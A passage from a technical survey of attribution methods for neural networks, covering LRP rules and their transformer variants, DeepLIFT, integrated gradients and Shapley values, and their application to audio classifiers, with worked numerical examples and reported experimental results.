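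This result means that LRP-0 on a ReLU network offers an attacker little beyond the gradient, because the map is only the gradient multiplied by the brightness of each pixel. The multiplication can mislead, since a dark pixel with a large gradient gets a low score although a small change there would have a large effect. The equivalence also explains why LRP-0 maps are noisy. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), which optimises heatmaps during training, notes that gradient times input is noisy in deep networks and reports that optimising epsilon-rule maps worked better. On ReLU networks, any advantage of LRP over the gradient has to come from rules other than LRP-0, which the user must choose.

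A pixel stored as 0 contributes nothing to the first layer, so LRP-0 and the epsilon rule always give it a score of 0. This matters when a blank area helps identify the image. Bach and colleagues observe that a handwritten 1 is recognisable partly because it lacks the horizontal bar of a 7. These rules can assign relevance to that empty space only if its pixels are encoded with non-zero values. In one of their digit experiments, Bach and colleagues shifted the pixel values to an average of zero, which gave the blank background small non-zero values, so it could receive relevance.

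### What biases do to conservation

Biases break the exact sum. Under LRP-0, the inputs of neuron $j$ receive

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right),$$

where $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ is the portion that passes from $j$ to $i$. If $h_1$ in the worked network had a bias of 1, it would equal 4 and the output would be 3. The scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ would still be −2 and 4, which add up to 2, and the missing 1 would belong to the bias. A bias can also inject relevance. A neuron with contributions of 3 and −2 and a bias of −0.5 has $z_j = 0.5$, and the formula gives a factor of 2, so its inputs receive twice the neuron's own relevance.

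One way to account for a bias's share of the relevance is to treat the bias as an extra neuron, as Bach and colleagues do. The total then balances, but that share never reaches the input. Another way is to spread the share evenly over the inputs, which restores the sum but credits pixels with something they did not contribute. Biases don't affect the equivalence with gradient times input as long as $z_j$ includes them. Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence only for networks without biases, where the scores also sum to the logit.

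### Contrastive variants

LRP explains one logit at a time, but evidence for one class is often evidence for others as well. For example, fur raises the logit of every dog breed. Suppose the worked network had a second class with logit $h_1 = 3$. Its z-plus map would be 1 and 2, the same ratio as the first class's 0.67 and 1.33. After rescaling, the two heatmaps would be identical, even though only the first class's logit depends on $h_2$.

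Contrastive variants subtract what the classes share. Contrastive LRP (CLRP) runs one pass for the target class and another for its competitors, and keeps the difference. Softmax-gradient LRP (SGLRP) does this in a single pass by changing the starting values. In place of the target's logit alone, every class $k$ gets a starting relevance that depends on the probabilities $p$:

$$R_c = p_c(1 - p_c), \qquad R_k = -p_c\,p_k \quad (k \neq c).$$

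If the target class has a probability of 0.67 and the other two have 0.24 and 0.09, SGLRP starts the target with a relevance of about 0.22 and the others with −0.16 and −0.06. The more probable of the other classes therefore subtracts more. The usual rules then propagate relevance back to the input, and contributions tend to cancel in regions that support the target and the other classes equally. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2020) bases its attack on SGLRP because the method distinguishes the target class well from the others.

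The starting values sum to zero, so the scores in an SGLRP map no longer divide the logit into contributions. The scores also shrink toward zero as the network becomes certain, so their sizes are hard to compare between images. Explaining the difference between two logits avoids both problems. For the two classes in the example, LRP-0 gives the difference scores of −3 and 2, which add up to −1, the first logit minus the second. These are the scores of $-h_2$, the only term that separates the classes. However, subtraction can't recover evidence that the propagation rule has discarded. If SGLRP uses z-plus in every layer of this example, the positive and negative starting values both pass through $h_1$, cancel there and leave a blank map.

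### Attention and normalisation

The basic rule assumes that a neuron's input is a sum of activations times fixed weights. Transformers violate this assumption in several places, including their attention layers. An attention layer computes three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, key and value. It compares queries with keys, applies a softmax to get attention weights that sum to 1, and uses these weights to average the values. In symbols, $A = \mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})$ and $O = AV$, where $d$ is the length of a key. Both $A$ and $V$ depend on the input, so there is no obvious way to divide the relevance of their product between them.

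Normalisation layers cause a different problem. They divide a token's numbers by a measure of their overall size, so doubling all the numbers leaves the output practically unchanged. The gradient times input scores add up to the rate at which the output changes as all the numbers are scaled together, so their total is close to zero. With typical settings, according to Achtibat and colleagues, linearising such a layer at its actual input assigns 99% of the relevance to a bias term.

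*XAI for Transformers* (2022) proposed treating the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants while computing the explanation. Attention and normalisation then become linear layers, so the ordinary rule applies and relevance is conserved again. The result equals gradient times input with those terms held constant, which makes it easy to program. Later papers call the method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. Queries and keys get no relevance, however, so the map doesn't show why the network attended to one token and not another.

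AttnLRP lets relevance flow through the attention weights too. It has a separate rule for each operation.

- When two quantities multiply, each gets half the relevance. For the attention weight of token $i$ at output position $j$, this gives $R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon} R_{O_{jp}}$, and the values get the other half by the same formula summed over $j$.
- At the softmax, with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $s_i$, the rule is $R_{x_i} = x_i\,(R_{s_i} - s_i \sum_k R_{s_k})$.
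- At a normalisation layer, relevance passes through the division unchanged, as in CP-LRP. Achtibat and colleagues derive this from an expansion around zero.

For example, suppose attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 average two values, 4 and 8, into an output of $3 + 2 = 5$. CP-LRP gives the values relevances of 3 and 2 and the weights none. AttnLRP gives the values 1.5 and 1, and the weights the same amounts. If the softmax inputs were 1.1 and 0, they receive about −0.41 and 0. The negative sign makes sense because more attention to the first token would pull the average toward its lower value. But relevance is not conserved, since the weights' total of 2.5 becomes −0.41 at the softmax inputs. Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss because a softmax whose inputs are all zero still produces equal positive weights, which they compare to a built-in bias. Earlier attempts to force conservation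 at this step often led to numerical instability.

To test the maps, Achtibat and colleagues replaced parts of the input in order of relevance, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, and measured the area between the two curves. A random order scored about 0. On a vision transformer classifying ImageNet photographs, CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the epsilon rule and 6.06 with the gamma rule, while AttnLRP, also with gamma, scored 6.19. Nearly all the improvement on images therefore came from using the gamma rule in the linear layers, rather than from the treatment of attention. Achtibat and colleagues add that $\gamma$ has to be adjusted for accurate results. The attention rules mattered more on the language model LLaMa 2, where neither method used gamma. There, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and CP-LRP 7.85 for predicting the next word in Wikipedia text.

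### Doubts about the transformer rules, and newer ones

When LRP splits the relevance of a product equally between two factors, the result depends on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at 2, 3 and 4, which equals 24. A program that computes $(x_1 x_2)x_3$ gives the inputs relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while one that computes $x_1(x_2 x_3)$ gives 12, 6 and 6. If it multiplied all three at once, the general form of the AttnLRP rule would assign 8 to each. The function and its gradient are the same in every case, so the relevances differ only because of how the code is written. The same problem arises in attention layers that omit the softmax, because programmers can compute them in either order. In the paper's experiments, small networks of this kind trained on handwritten digits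 produced different relevance maps under the two orders.

They also compared both methods with leave-one-out scores, which measure how the output changes when a single feature is removed. When the language model BERT classified film reviews, CP-LRP agreed better with these scores than AttnLRP did. Freezing the attention weights helped most in the middle and late layers, while the AttnLRP rule could be better in the early ones. This doesn't contradict the results of Achtibat and colleagues, because a method can do well when many words are removed in succession and worse when only one is. The single-word test is more relevant to an attacker limited to one change.

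*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that whether AttnLRP or freezing the attention weights works better depends on the model. Arras and colleagues had language models choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, attributed the difference between the two logits to the input tokens, and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. On a small Llama 3 model, it was in 88% of cases with AttnLRP and 69% with frozen attention weights. On the small GPT-2, frozen weights did better, with 74% against 71% for AttnLRP. They couldn't explain the reversal, because the two models have mostly similar components. Their test also assumes that a model which picks the right verb form relies on the subject to do so.

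AttnLRP, like CP-LRP, is provably equivalent to gradient times input on a slightly modified network, in which the software treats half of each product as a constant. This implementation ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original program.

Other recent work extends the rules to parts of the transformer that earlier versions neglected. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that LRP should also assign relevance to a token's position, which the network uses along with the token's content. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which attaches rules to elementary operations such as additions and multiplications, so each type of layer doesn't need its own. It goes backwards through the record of operations that the software keeps for computing gradients. When it can't yet divide the relevance at a step, it stores that step and completes it later. This makes LRP easier to apply to a new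 architecture, but it doesn't by itself remove the dependence on the order of multiplication, because that order is part of the record.

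## How DeepLIFT compares an input with a reference

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) explains why a network's output for one input differs from its output for a neutral input called the reference. For a handwritten digit, the reference might be a blank image. DeepLIFT assigns each feature a share of the difference between the two outputs. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) designed the method partly because the gradient can be zero for a feature on which the output depends heavily. LRP-0 has the same fault on ReLU networks, where it equals gradient times input.

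### Multipliers and the Rescale rule

DeepLIFT runs both inputs through the network and records how much each neuron's activation differs between the two runs. Write $\Delta t = t - t^0$ for the difference at a neuron $t$, where $t^0$ is its activation on the reference. The contributions $C$ of the neurons $x_i$ that feed into $t$ must add up to this difference, a requirement called summation-to-delta:

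$$\sum_i C_{x_i \to t} = \Delta t.$$

Dividing a contribution by the difference that caused it gives a multiplier, $m_{x \to t} = C_{x \to t}/\Delta x$. It works like a slope, but over the whole step from the reference to the input. Multipliers combine across layers in the same way as gradients:

$$m_{x_i \to z} = \sum_j m_{x_i \to y_j}\, m_{y_j \to z}.$$

One backward pass therefore gives the multiplier of every pixel, and multiplying it by the pixel's difference from the reference gives the pixel's contribution.

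In a linear layer, the multipliers are the weights. The bias is the same in both runs and cancels out, so DeepLIFT, unlike LRP, needs no rule for handling the bias's share. For a non-linear function with one input, such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to $\Delta y / \Delta x$. If the neuron's input is very close to its reference value, the software uses the ordinary gradient to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

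One example is the function $y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, which equals the sum of its inputs until that sum reaches 1 and stays at 1 for larger sums. The input is $(1, 1)$ and the reference is $(0, 0)$.

1. The sum inside the ReLU is −1 at the input and 1 at the reference, a difference of −2.
2. The ReLU's output is 0 at the input and 1 at the reference, a difference of −1. Its multiplier is $-1/-2 = 0.5$.
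3. The multiplier from each input to the sum is −1, and from the ReLU to $y$ it is also −1. The product along the path is $(-1)(0.5)(-1) = 0.5$.
4. Each input differs from its reference by 1, so each contributes 0.5. Together they account for the rise in $y$ from 0 to 1.

The gradient at $(1, 1)$ is zero, and setting either input alone to zero leaves $y$ at 1, so both gradients and removing one feature at a time miss the effect. DeepLIFT's scores describe the combined effect of the two inputs, and an attacker who dimmed only one of them would not change $y$.

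DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in the scores. Suppose a ReLU has a bias of −10, so its output stays at zero until its input exceeds 10. As the input crosses 10, gradient times input jumps from 0 to 10 for the input and from 0 to −10 for the bias. DeepLIFT with a zero reference gives the input a contribution equal to the neuron's output, which grows gradually from zero.

Both examples contain a bias. Ancona and colleagues proved that the Rescale rule gives the same scores as LRP-0 when the network has no biases, the reference is all zeros, and every non-linear function maps zero to zero. Under these conditions, the bias-free network in the LRP example would again get −2 and 4.

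Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the logit, because probabilities distort the scores. Suppose a sigmoid turns the logit $x_1 + x_2$ into a probability, and the reference is $(0, 0)$, where the probability is 0.5. At $(50, 0)$, $x_1$ contributes 0.5 to the probability. At $(100, 100)$, it contributes only 0.25, although its contribution to the logit has doubled. For a softmax, they suggest subtracting each input's average contribution across all classes, which removes evidence that every class shares.

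### Contributions that cancel

The Rescale rule can miss a feature's importance when positive and negative contributions cancel inside a neuron. For example, a network can compute the smaller of two numbers as $\min(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. At $(5, 3)$ with reference $(0, 0)$, the ReLU's input and output are both 2, so its multiplier is 1. The first input contributes 5 directly and −5 through the ReLU, a total of 0, and the second input gets credit for the entire output of 3, even though setting either input to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

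The RevealCancel rule separates the positive part $\Delta z^+$ of the change in a neuron's input from the negative part $\Delta z^-$. It measures the effect of each part twice, once on its own and once after the other part has been added, and takes the average. For a neuron $y = f(z)$ with reference input $z^0$, the positive part gets

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\big[f(z^0 + \Delta z^+) - f(z^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(z^0 + \Delta z^- + \Delta z^+) - f(z^0 + \Delta z^-)\big],$$

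and $\Delta y^-$ follows by exchanging the signs. In the example, $\Delta z^+ = 5$ and $\Delta z^- = -3$. Adding 5 first raises the ReLU from 0 to 5, and adding it after −3 raises it from 0 to 2, so $\Delta y^+ = 3.5$. Adding −3 first changes nothing, and adding it after 5 lowers the ReLU from 5 to 2, so $\Delta y^- = -1.5$. The first input therefore contributes $5 - 3.5 = 1.5$ to the minimum, and the second contributes 1.5 as well.

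However, RevealCancel can amplify noise. For example, a ReLU with a bias of −2 and a zero reference outputs zero both at the reference and when its inputs contribute 3 and −2. Rescale then passes nothing back, but RevealCancel passes back 0.5 and −0.5 because the positive contribution alone would have activated the neuron. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer Rescale where such weak inputs are likely to be noise.

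### The choice of reference

A contribution is a multiplier times a difference from the reference, so any pixel that equals its reference value scores 0. With a black reference, this applies to every black pixel. Suppose a row of five pixels, $(1, 0, 0, 0, 1)$, shows a dark object on a bright background, and a linear classifier looks for this pattern with the logit

$$S = x_1 - x_2 - x_3 - x_4 + x_5.$$

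The logit is 2. In the blurred reference below, each pixel is the mean of the original pixel and its two neighbours, and the bright background continues beyond the row.

| Reference | Pixel values | Contributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2 |
| Average grey | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Blurred | 0.67, 0.33, 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.33, 0.33, 0, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.33 |

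Every row uses the same classifier and image, and all the pixel weights are the same size. DeepLIFT credits only the background when the reference is black, every pixel equally when it is grey, and the object's edges but not its centre when it is blurred. All three maps are correct, but each measures the change from a different reference. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, studied this problem in image classifiers and concluded that each reference encodes an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing, and that changing the reference can significantly alter the interpretation.

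Shrikumar and colleagues use knowledge of the subject to choose the reference. For digits, they used a blank image because zero is the background value. For DNA, they used the average frequency of each letter, or averaged the scores over several references made by shuffling the sequence. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) presents another method that needs a reference, and recommends an input with a score near zero and no recognisable content. It suggests a black image for object recognition, and the counterpart for sound would be silence. A near-zero score isn't enough by itself, because an adversary could slightly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, and using that photograph as the reference could leave traces of the alteration in the map.

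### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

The method of Sundararajan and colleagues, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$C_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

These scores also add up to the difference between the two outputs. In the saturation example, the gradient with respect to each input is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so each input scores 0.5, as in DeepLIFT. For the minimum at $(5, 3)$, the second input is smaller along the whole line, so integrated gradients gives 0 and 3, like Rescale. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations usually bring the sum within 5% of the exact value.

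DeepLIFT approximates this average in a single backward pass by using the average slope of each non-linear function separately. The product of these averages can differ from the average of the products, so the two methods can disagree. But Ancona and colleagues found DeepLIFT a good approximation in most of their tests, especially on simple models. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes Rescale as integrated gradients applied layer by layer, and predicts similar results when the network has few layers.

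Shapley values, which come from game theory, share out the output differently. The features are changed one at a time from their reference values to their actual values, and the effect of each change on the output is recorded. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders. For the minimum at $(5, 3)$, whichever input is changed first adds nothing and the other adds 3, so each gets 1.5. RevealCancel applies the same averaging inside each neuron, to the positive and negative parts of its input, and gives the same scores in this example. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between this equal split and crediting only the smaller input somewhat subjective. They also point out that the intermediate steps mix the input with the reference, so the resulting images may look unlike anything the network saw in training.

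Exact Shapley values are impractical for images because there are too many orders to evaluate. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced Deep SHAP, which computes Shapley values for small components of a network and combines them with DeepLIFT's multipliers. It usually averages DeepLIFT scores over many references, so the contributions add up to the output minus the average output over those references.

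Averaging the scores over many references gives a different result from using one average image as the reference. Suppose a pixel is black (0) in half the references and white (1) in the other half, and a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$. For a white input pixel, the grey average gives a contribution of 0.5. The black reference also gives 0.5, but the white one gives 0, so the average of the two scores is 0.25. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) argues that a single average reference is the wrong choice for non-linear models. Even with many references, DeepSHAP remains an approximation. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes DeepLIFT's estimates of Shapley values as biased and lists a less biased alternative, DASP. But DASP has to evaluate the model at least once per feature, or more than 150,000 times for a colour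 photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

### The original experiments

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a convolutional network that classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. They tried to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3, by erasing pixels. They subtracted each pixel's score for the new digit from its score for the original and erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels, or 20% of the image. They measured how far this shifted the network's log-odds toward the new digit on 1,000 images.

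DeepLIFT with RevealCancel shifted the log-odds more than integrated gradients, gradient times input or Guided Backpropagation. Using Rescale instead made the results worse. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, so Shrikumar and colleagues suggested that saturation is uncommon on this data. RevealCancel's advantage therefore probably came from how it treats cancelling contributions.

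This test resembles a map-guided attack, but the changes were conspicuous, and Shrikumar and colleagues compared the attribution methods only with one another, not with randomly chosen pixels. They only removed ink, whereas an attacker could also add it. A map made with a blank reference gives every blank pixel a score of 0, so it doesn't show where adding ink would have the most effect.

Their other experiment used artificial DNA, where they knew which parts of the input should matter. They generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of each of two short patterns, the binding sites of the proteins GATA1 and TAL1. Equal numbers of sequences contained both patterns, only GATA1, only TAL1, and neither. They trained a network on three yes-or-no tasks: detecting GATA1, detecting TAL1, and detecting both together.

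Detecting TAL1 and GATA1 together is similar to computing a minimum, because either pattern is useless without the other. On this task, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a total score of zero or less, even though both patterns were present. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel and Guided Backpropagation (multiplied by the input's difference from the reference) never did, but Guided Backpropagation wrongly credited TAL1 on the task of detecting GATA1. Using Rescale on the convolutional layers and RevealCancel on the fully connected one gave the cleanest maps. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that inactive neurons in the convolutional layers had received only noise, which Rescale suppresses. As with LRP, the map depends on the rule chosen for each layer, and the best choice here differed from the one for MNIST.

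### Equivalent networks and multiplied activations

DeepLIFT's scores can depend on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks to show this:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The networks $f$ and $g$ give the same output for every input. When $x_1$ is below 1, both outputs are zero, and otherwise the two formulas agree. At $(3, 1)$ with reference $(0, 0)$, both outputs rise from 0 to 1. In $f$, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises by 1, so its multiplier is 0.5, and Rescale gives the inputs 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the outer ReLU's multiplier is 1 and the inner ReLU's is 2/3, so Rescale gives 2 and −1. Integrated gradients uses only the gradients of the whole function,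 so it gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. RevealCancel also gives these scores for both networks here, but it doesn't guarantee agreement in general.

Sundararajan and colleagues worry that two training runs could produce different weights for the same function, and that the maps would then differ for no good reason. They treat independence from the implementation as an axiom that every attribution method should satisfy. They also argue that a set of such axioms uniquely justifies integrated gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness under other sets of axioms.

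DeepLIFT has a more basic failure on networks that multiply activations together, because its contributions no longer add up to the change in output. Ancona and colleagues use the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ as an example. At $(3, 2)$ with reference $(0, 0)$, the output rises from 0 to 4. If the software applies Rescale to the ReLUs and the ordinary gradient to the product, each input gets a contribution of 4, for a total of 8. Integrated gradients gives 2.67 and 1.33, which total 4. DeepLIFT also failed to produce meaningful results on an LSTM, a network for sequences that uses multiplication to control what stays in its memory. Ancona and colleagues advise against the Rescale formulation for such models.

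Attention layers multiply activations too. *Whatcha lookin' at?* (2019), a study of how the language model BERT answers questions, used a custom backward pass for DeepLIFT because the existing software could not handle BERT's attention modules. Anyone who reports DeepLIFT scores for a transformer therefore has to state the reference, the rules, and how the implementation divides each product's contribution between the multiplied activations.

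## Applying the methods to audio, text, video and multimodal models

All three methods can be applied to inputs other than images. Grad-CAM works on any layer of feature maps, LRP on any network with a propagation rule for every layer, and DeepLIFT on any input with a suitable reference. For audio, the main decision is whether to score spectrogram cells, waveform samples, frequencies, or whole phonemes or words. Scores for the same prediction can look concentrated in one of these forms and evenly spread in another.

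### Spectrograms as images

The simplest approach is to train an image network on spectrograms and run the usual software on it. Colussi and Ntalampiras (2021) did this in *Interpreting Deep Urban Sound Classification in Driving Environment Using Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, for a system meant to help deaf drivers. They took clips of ten kinds of city sound from UrbanSound8K, a public collection of 8,732 recordings, converted them into 220-by-220-pixel colour images, and trained a version of AlexNet on them. One version used mel-spectrograms, whose frequency axis follows the human sense of pitch, and reached over 95% accuracy. Another used constant-Q spectrograms, which space frequencies geometrically, and came close to 90%.

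The LRP maps, averaged over each class, highlighted narrow frequency bands for sirens and car horns, and low frequencies for idling engines. Colussi and Ntalampiras found that this agreed well with human hearing. The averages were not very informative for gunshots, because the shots came at different moments in the clips, but maps of individual clips highlighted the sharp peak of the shot.

These maps are weak evidence about the network because the flat rule treats all weights as equal, so each neuron's relevance splits evenly over its inputs. Colussi and Ntalampiras describe the result as independent of the model and the data. If every layer used this rule, maps for different sounds could differ only through the max-pooling layers, which typically pass relevance to the cell with the largest value. Colussi and Ntalampiras also laid the maps over the spectrograms before judging them by eye,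 and did not test whether removing the marked regions changed the predictions.

A spectrogram also differs from a photograph in ways that affect how to read an attribution map. A dog moved sideways or upwards in a photograph is still a dog, but a sound moved along the frequency axis changes pitch and perhaps class, while moving it along the time axis only delays it. Objects in a photograph hide one another, so a pixel usually belongs to one object, whereas overlapping sounds add together. If one sound has an amplitude of 3 in a cell and another has 4, the combined amplitude can be anything from 1 to 7, depending on their phases. A high score for that cell doesn't show which sound the network used, and erasing the cell removes part of both.

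Silence is the natural reference for sound, but only some representations encode it as zero. Many networks use the logarithm of the mel-spectrogram, where zero corresponds to an energy of 1, which is a moderate sound. Silence becomes a large negative number, about −6.9 if the software adds 0.001 before taking the natural logarithm. DeepLIFT users can set that number as the reference. LRP-0 and the epsilon rule have no such setting, so on these inputs they always give a score of zero to cells with an energy of exactly 1 and can give large scores to silent cells.

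### Raw samples

Networks that take the waveform directly avoid the problem with the logarithm, since a silent sample is 0. LRP and DeepLIFT give a score to each of the 16,000 or more samples in a typical second of audio. These scores are hard to interpret. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that identifies the frequency of a single sine wave. The evidence lies in the spacing of the peaks and troughs, so no particular one matters. In a network that recognised a speaker's sex from a recording, LRP spread the relevance fairly evenly over the loud part of the signal, and the map gave no indication of how the network decided.

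### Explaining a waveform network in frequency

Vielhaben and colleagues solve this problem by inserting two extra layers before the network. The first applies the Fourier transform, which rewrites the waveform as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The second applies its inverse, which restores the waveform. The network receives the same samples, so its prediction doesn't change and it needs no retraining. But the inverse transform is a linear layer, so LRP can propagate relevance one step further back, from the samples to the frequencies. Vielhaben and colleagues call the pair of layers a virtual inspection layer, and its combination with LRP is DFT-LRP, after the discrete Fourier transform.

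Let $c_{k,n}$ be the amount that the wave of frequency $k$ adds to sample $n$, so that $x_n = \sum_k c_{k,n}$. The relevance of each sample splits in proportion to these amounts, as under LRP-0:

$$R_k = \sum_n \frac{c_{k,n}}{x_n}\,R_n.$$

The total relevance stays the same. In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

For example, suppose a recording has four samples, $(3, 1, 3, 1)$, and a linear classifier detects rapid alternation with the logit $S = x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4 = 4$. The signal is the sum of a constant 2 and a wave that alternates between 1 and −1.

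| Feature | Values | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| The four samples | 3, 1, 3, 1 | 3, −1, 3, −1 |
| Constant part | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 in total |
| Alternating wave | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 4 in total |

In the time domain, two samples appear to count for the class and two against it. In the frequency domain, all the relevance belongs to the alternating wave that the classifier detects.

DFT-LRP can also produce a map over time and frequency by using short windows, with the usual trade-off between precision in time and in frequency. Vielhaben and colleagues measured this effect on artificial signals of 2,560 samples. A small network identified which of four target frequencies were present with 99.9% accuracy, so they assumed that a correct map would place positive relevance only on the frequencies present. Those frequencies received 94% of the positive relevance when the transform covered the whole signal,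 80% with windows half the signal's length, and 36% with windows a tenth of its length. A plain gradient map for the same predictions scored 51% regardless of the window, so the map with the shortest windows did worse than the gradient on this measure.

LRP, integrated gradients and gradient times input got the same scores in this test because the network was nearly linear. The experiment therefore supports the inspection layer more than LRP. *Explanation Space* (2024) objects that the method works only with LRP and is needlessly complex. The first objection is too strong, since Vielhaben and colleagues also used the inspection layer with the gradient and integrated gradients.

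Networks that take different inputs can be compared if their maps are in a common form. Vielhaben and colleagues trained two networks to recognise a speaker's sex from spoken digits, one using waveforms and the other using the strength of each frequency. The correlation between their frequency maps was only 0.43 on average. For male voices, the waveform network's most relevant bands were 99–156 Hz, which is in the range of the voice's base frequency, and two bands near its multiples. The frequency network relied mostly on the base frequency. It was more accurate (98% against 92%), but for female voices its map also marked 18–20 Hz, which is below the range of any voice and contains only noise.

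They also planted a shortcut by adding noise to every spoken zero in the training data. The resulting network classified 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the digit. Its time map differed visibly from a normal network's only at the start and end of the recording, where relevance appeared although nobody was speaking. Its frequency map showed relevance concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was. Anyone who looked only at the time map could easily have missed the shortcut.

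### Waveform and spectrogram networks compared

Frommholz and colleagues applied DFT-LRP to the more difficult sounds of UrbanSound8K. They cut the recordings into one-second pieces of 16,000 samples and trained two networks. One took the waveform and had four convolutional layers. The other, YAMNet, had 13 convolutional layers and took a log-mel-spectrogram of 64 frequency bands by 20 time steps, which contains no phase. The waveform network reached a test accuracy of 54.9% and YAMNet 53.5%, both far below the results of Colussi and Ntalampiras, who split the clips at random. A random split can put pieces of one recording in both the training and the test set, which makes the task easier.

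To compare the networks, Frommholz and colleagues converted the waveform network's relevance to the same 64 bands. The most relevant frequency for drilling was 1,414 Hz in the waveform network and 528 Hz in YAMNet. For car horns, the frequencies were 791 Hz and 201 Hz, and for children playing they were close, at 528 Hz and 482 Hz. On one siren, the waveform network's map followed the periodic rise and fall in pitch, while YAMNet's marked the same frequencies continuously.

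YAMNet's maps were almost as similar between classes as within a class, with average cosine similarities of 0.584 and 0.593. Frommholz and colleagues conclude that the waveform network learned features more specific to each class than YAMNet did. But they applied the z-plus rule, which discards negative evidence, to 13 convolutional layers in YAMNet and only four in the waveform network, so the rule may have made YAMNet's maps alike.

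The paper's other evidence doesn't depend on LRP. Raising or lowering the pitch of the sirens by seven semitones reduced accuracy on them by 25 percentage points for YAMNet and by 9.7 for the waveform network. A high-pass filter, which removes low frequencies, lowered YAMNet's accuracy by 18.2 points and the waveform network's by 4.4. The paper gives the filter's cut-off as 3,000 Hz in one place and 300 Hz in another, so it's unclear how much of the sound was removed. These results suggest that YAMNet relies more on pitch than the waveform network does. They don't confirm the individual maps, because nobody tested removing the band that each map had marked.

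### Grouping scores by phoneme and word

For speech, researchers can add up the scores within units that listeners recognise, such as phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language (like the "s" and the "t" in "stop"). Gupta, Ravanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice*, used a four-step method to group scores by phoneme for classifiers that tell recorded speech from synthetic speech.

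1. Compute an ordinary attribution map on the spectrogram.
2. Use a speech recogniser to find where each phoneme starts and ends.
3. Add up or average the scores within each phoneme.
4. Keep the few phonemes with the highest totals and mark their entire time spans, at all frequencies.

They tested whether removing the marked spans lowered the classifier's output. For voices made with the synthesiser FastSpeech2, removing the phonemes that DeepLIFT ranked highest lowered it by 0.346 on average, while using the original DeepLIFT map as a mask lowered it by only 0.00003. Most of this improvement came from removing whole phonemes, since removing random ones lowered the output by 0.27. DeepLIFT's ranking added less than 0.08. For another synthesiser, Tacotron2, removing phonemes chosen with the plain gradient lowered the output less than removing random ones (0.015 against 0.037). When scores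 were grouped by phoneme, averaging them worked better for Tacotron2 and adding them up worked better for FastSpeech2, so the method had to be adjusted to the kind of fake.

Grad-CAM can also provide the scores. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (Taylor, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) used it to study a detector of fake speech. A pretrained network, WavLM, turns the recording into a sequence of frames, and a small convolutional classifier produces one logit for "genuine" and one for "fake". Taylor and colleagues computed a Grad-CAM map for each logit at the last convolutional layer and aligned both maps with the recording's phonemes and pauses.

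On ASVspoof 5, a public test set of genuine and fake speech, the importance of several phonemes differed significantly between methods of making the fakes. The importance of pauses also differed, notably between synthesised speech and converted voices. The detector's equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where it misses fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech) varied widely, from below 4% in some cases to above 20–40% in others.

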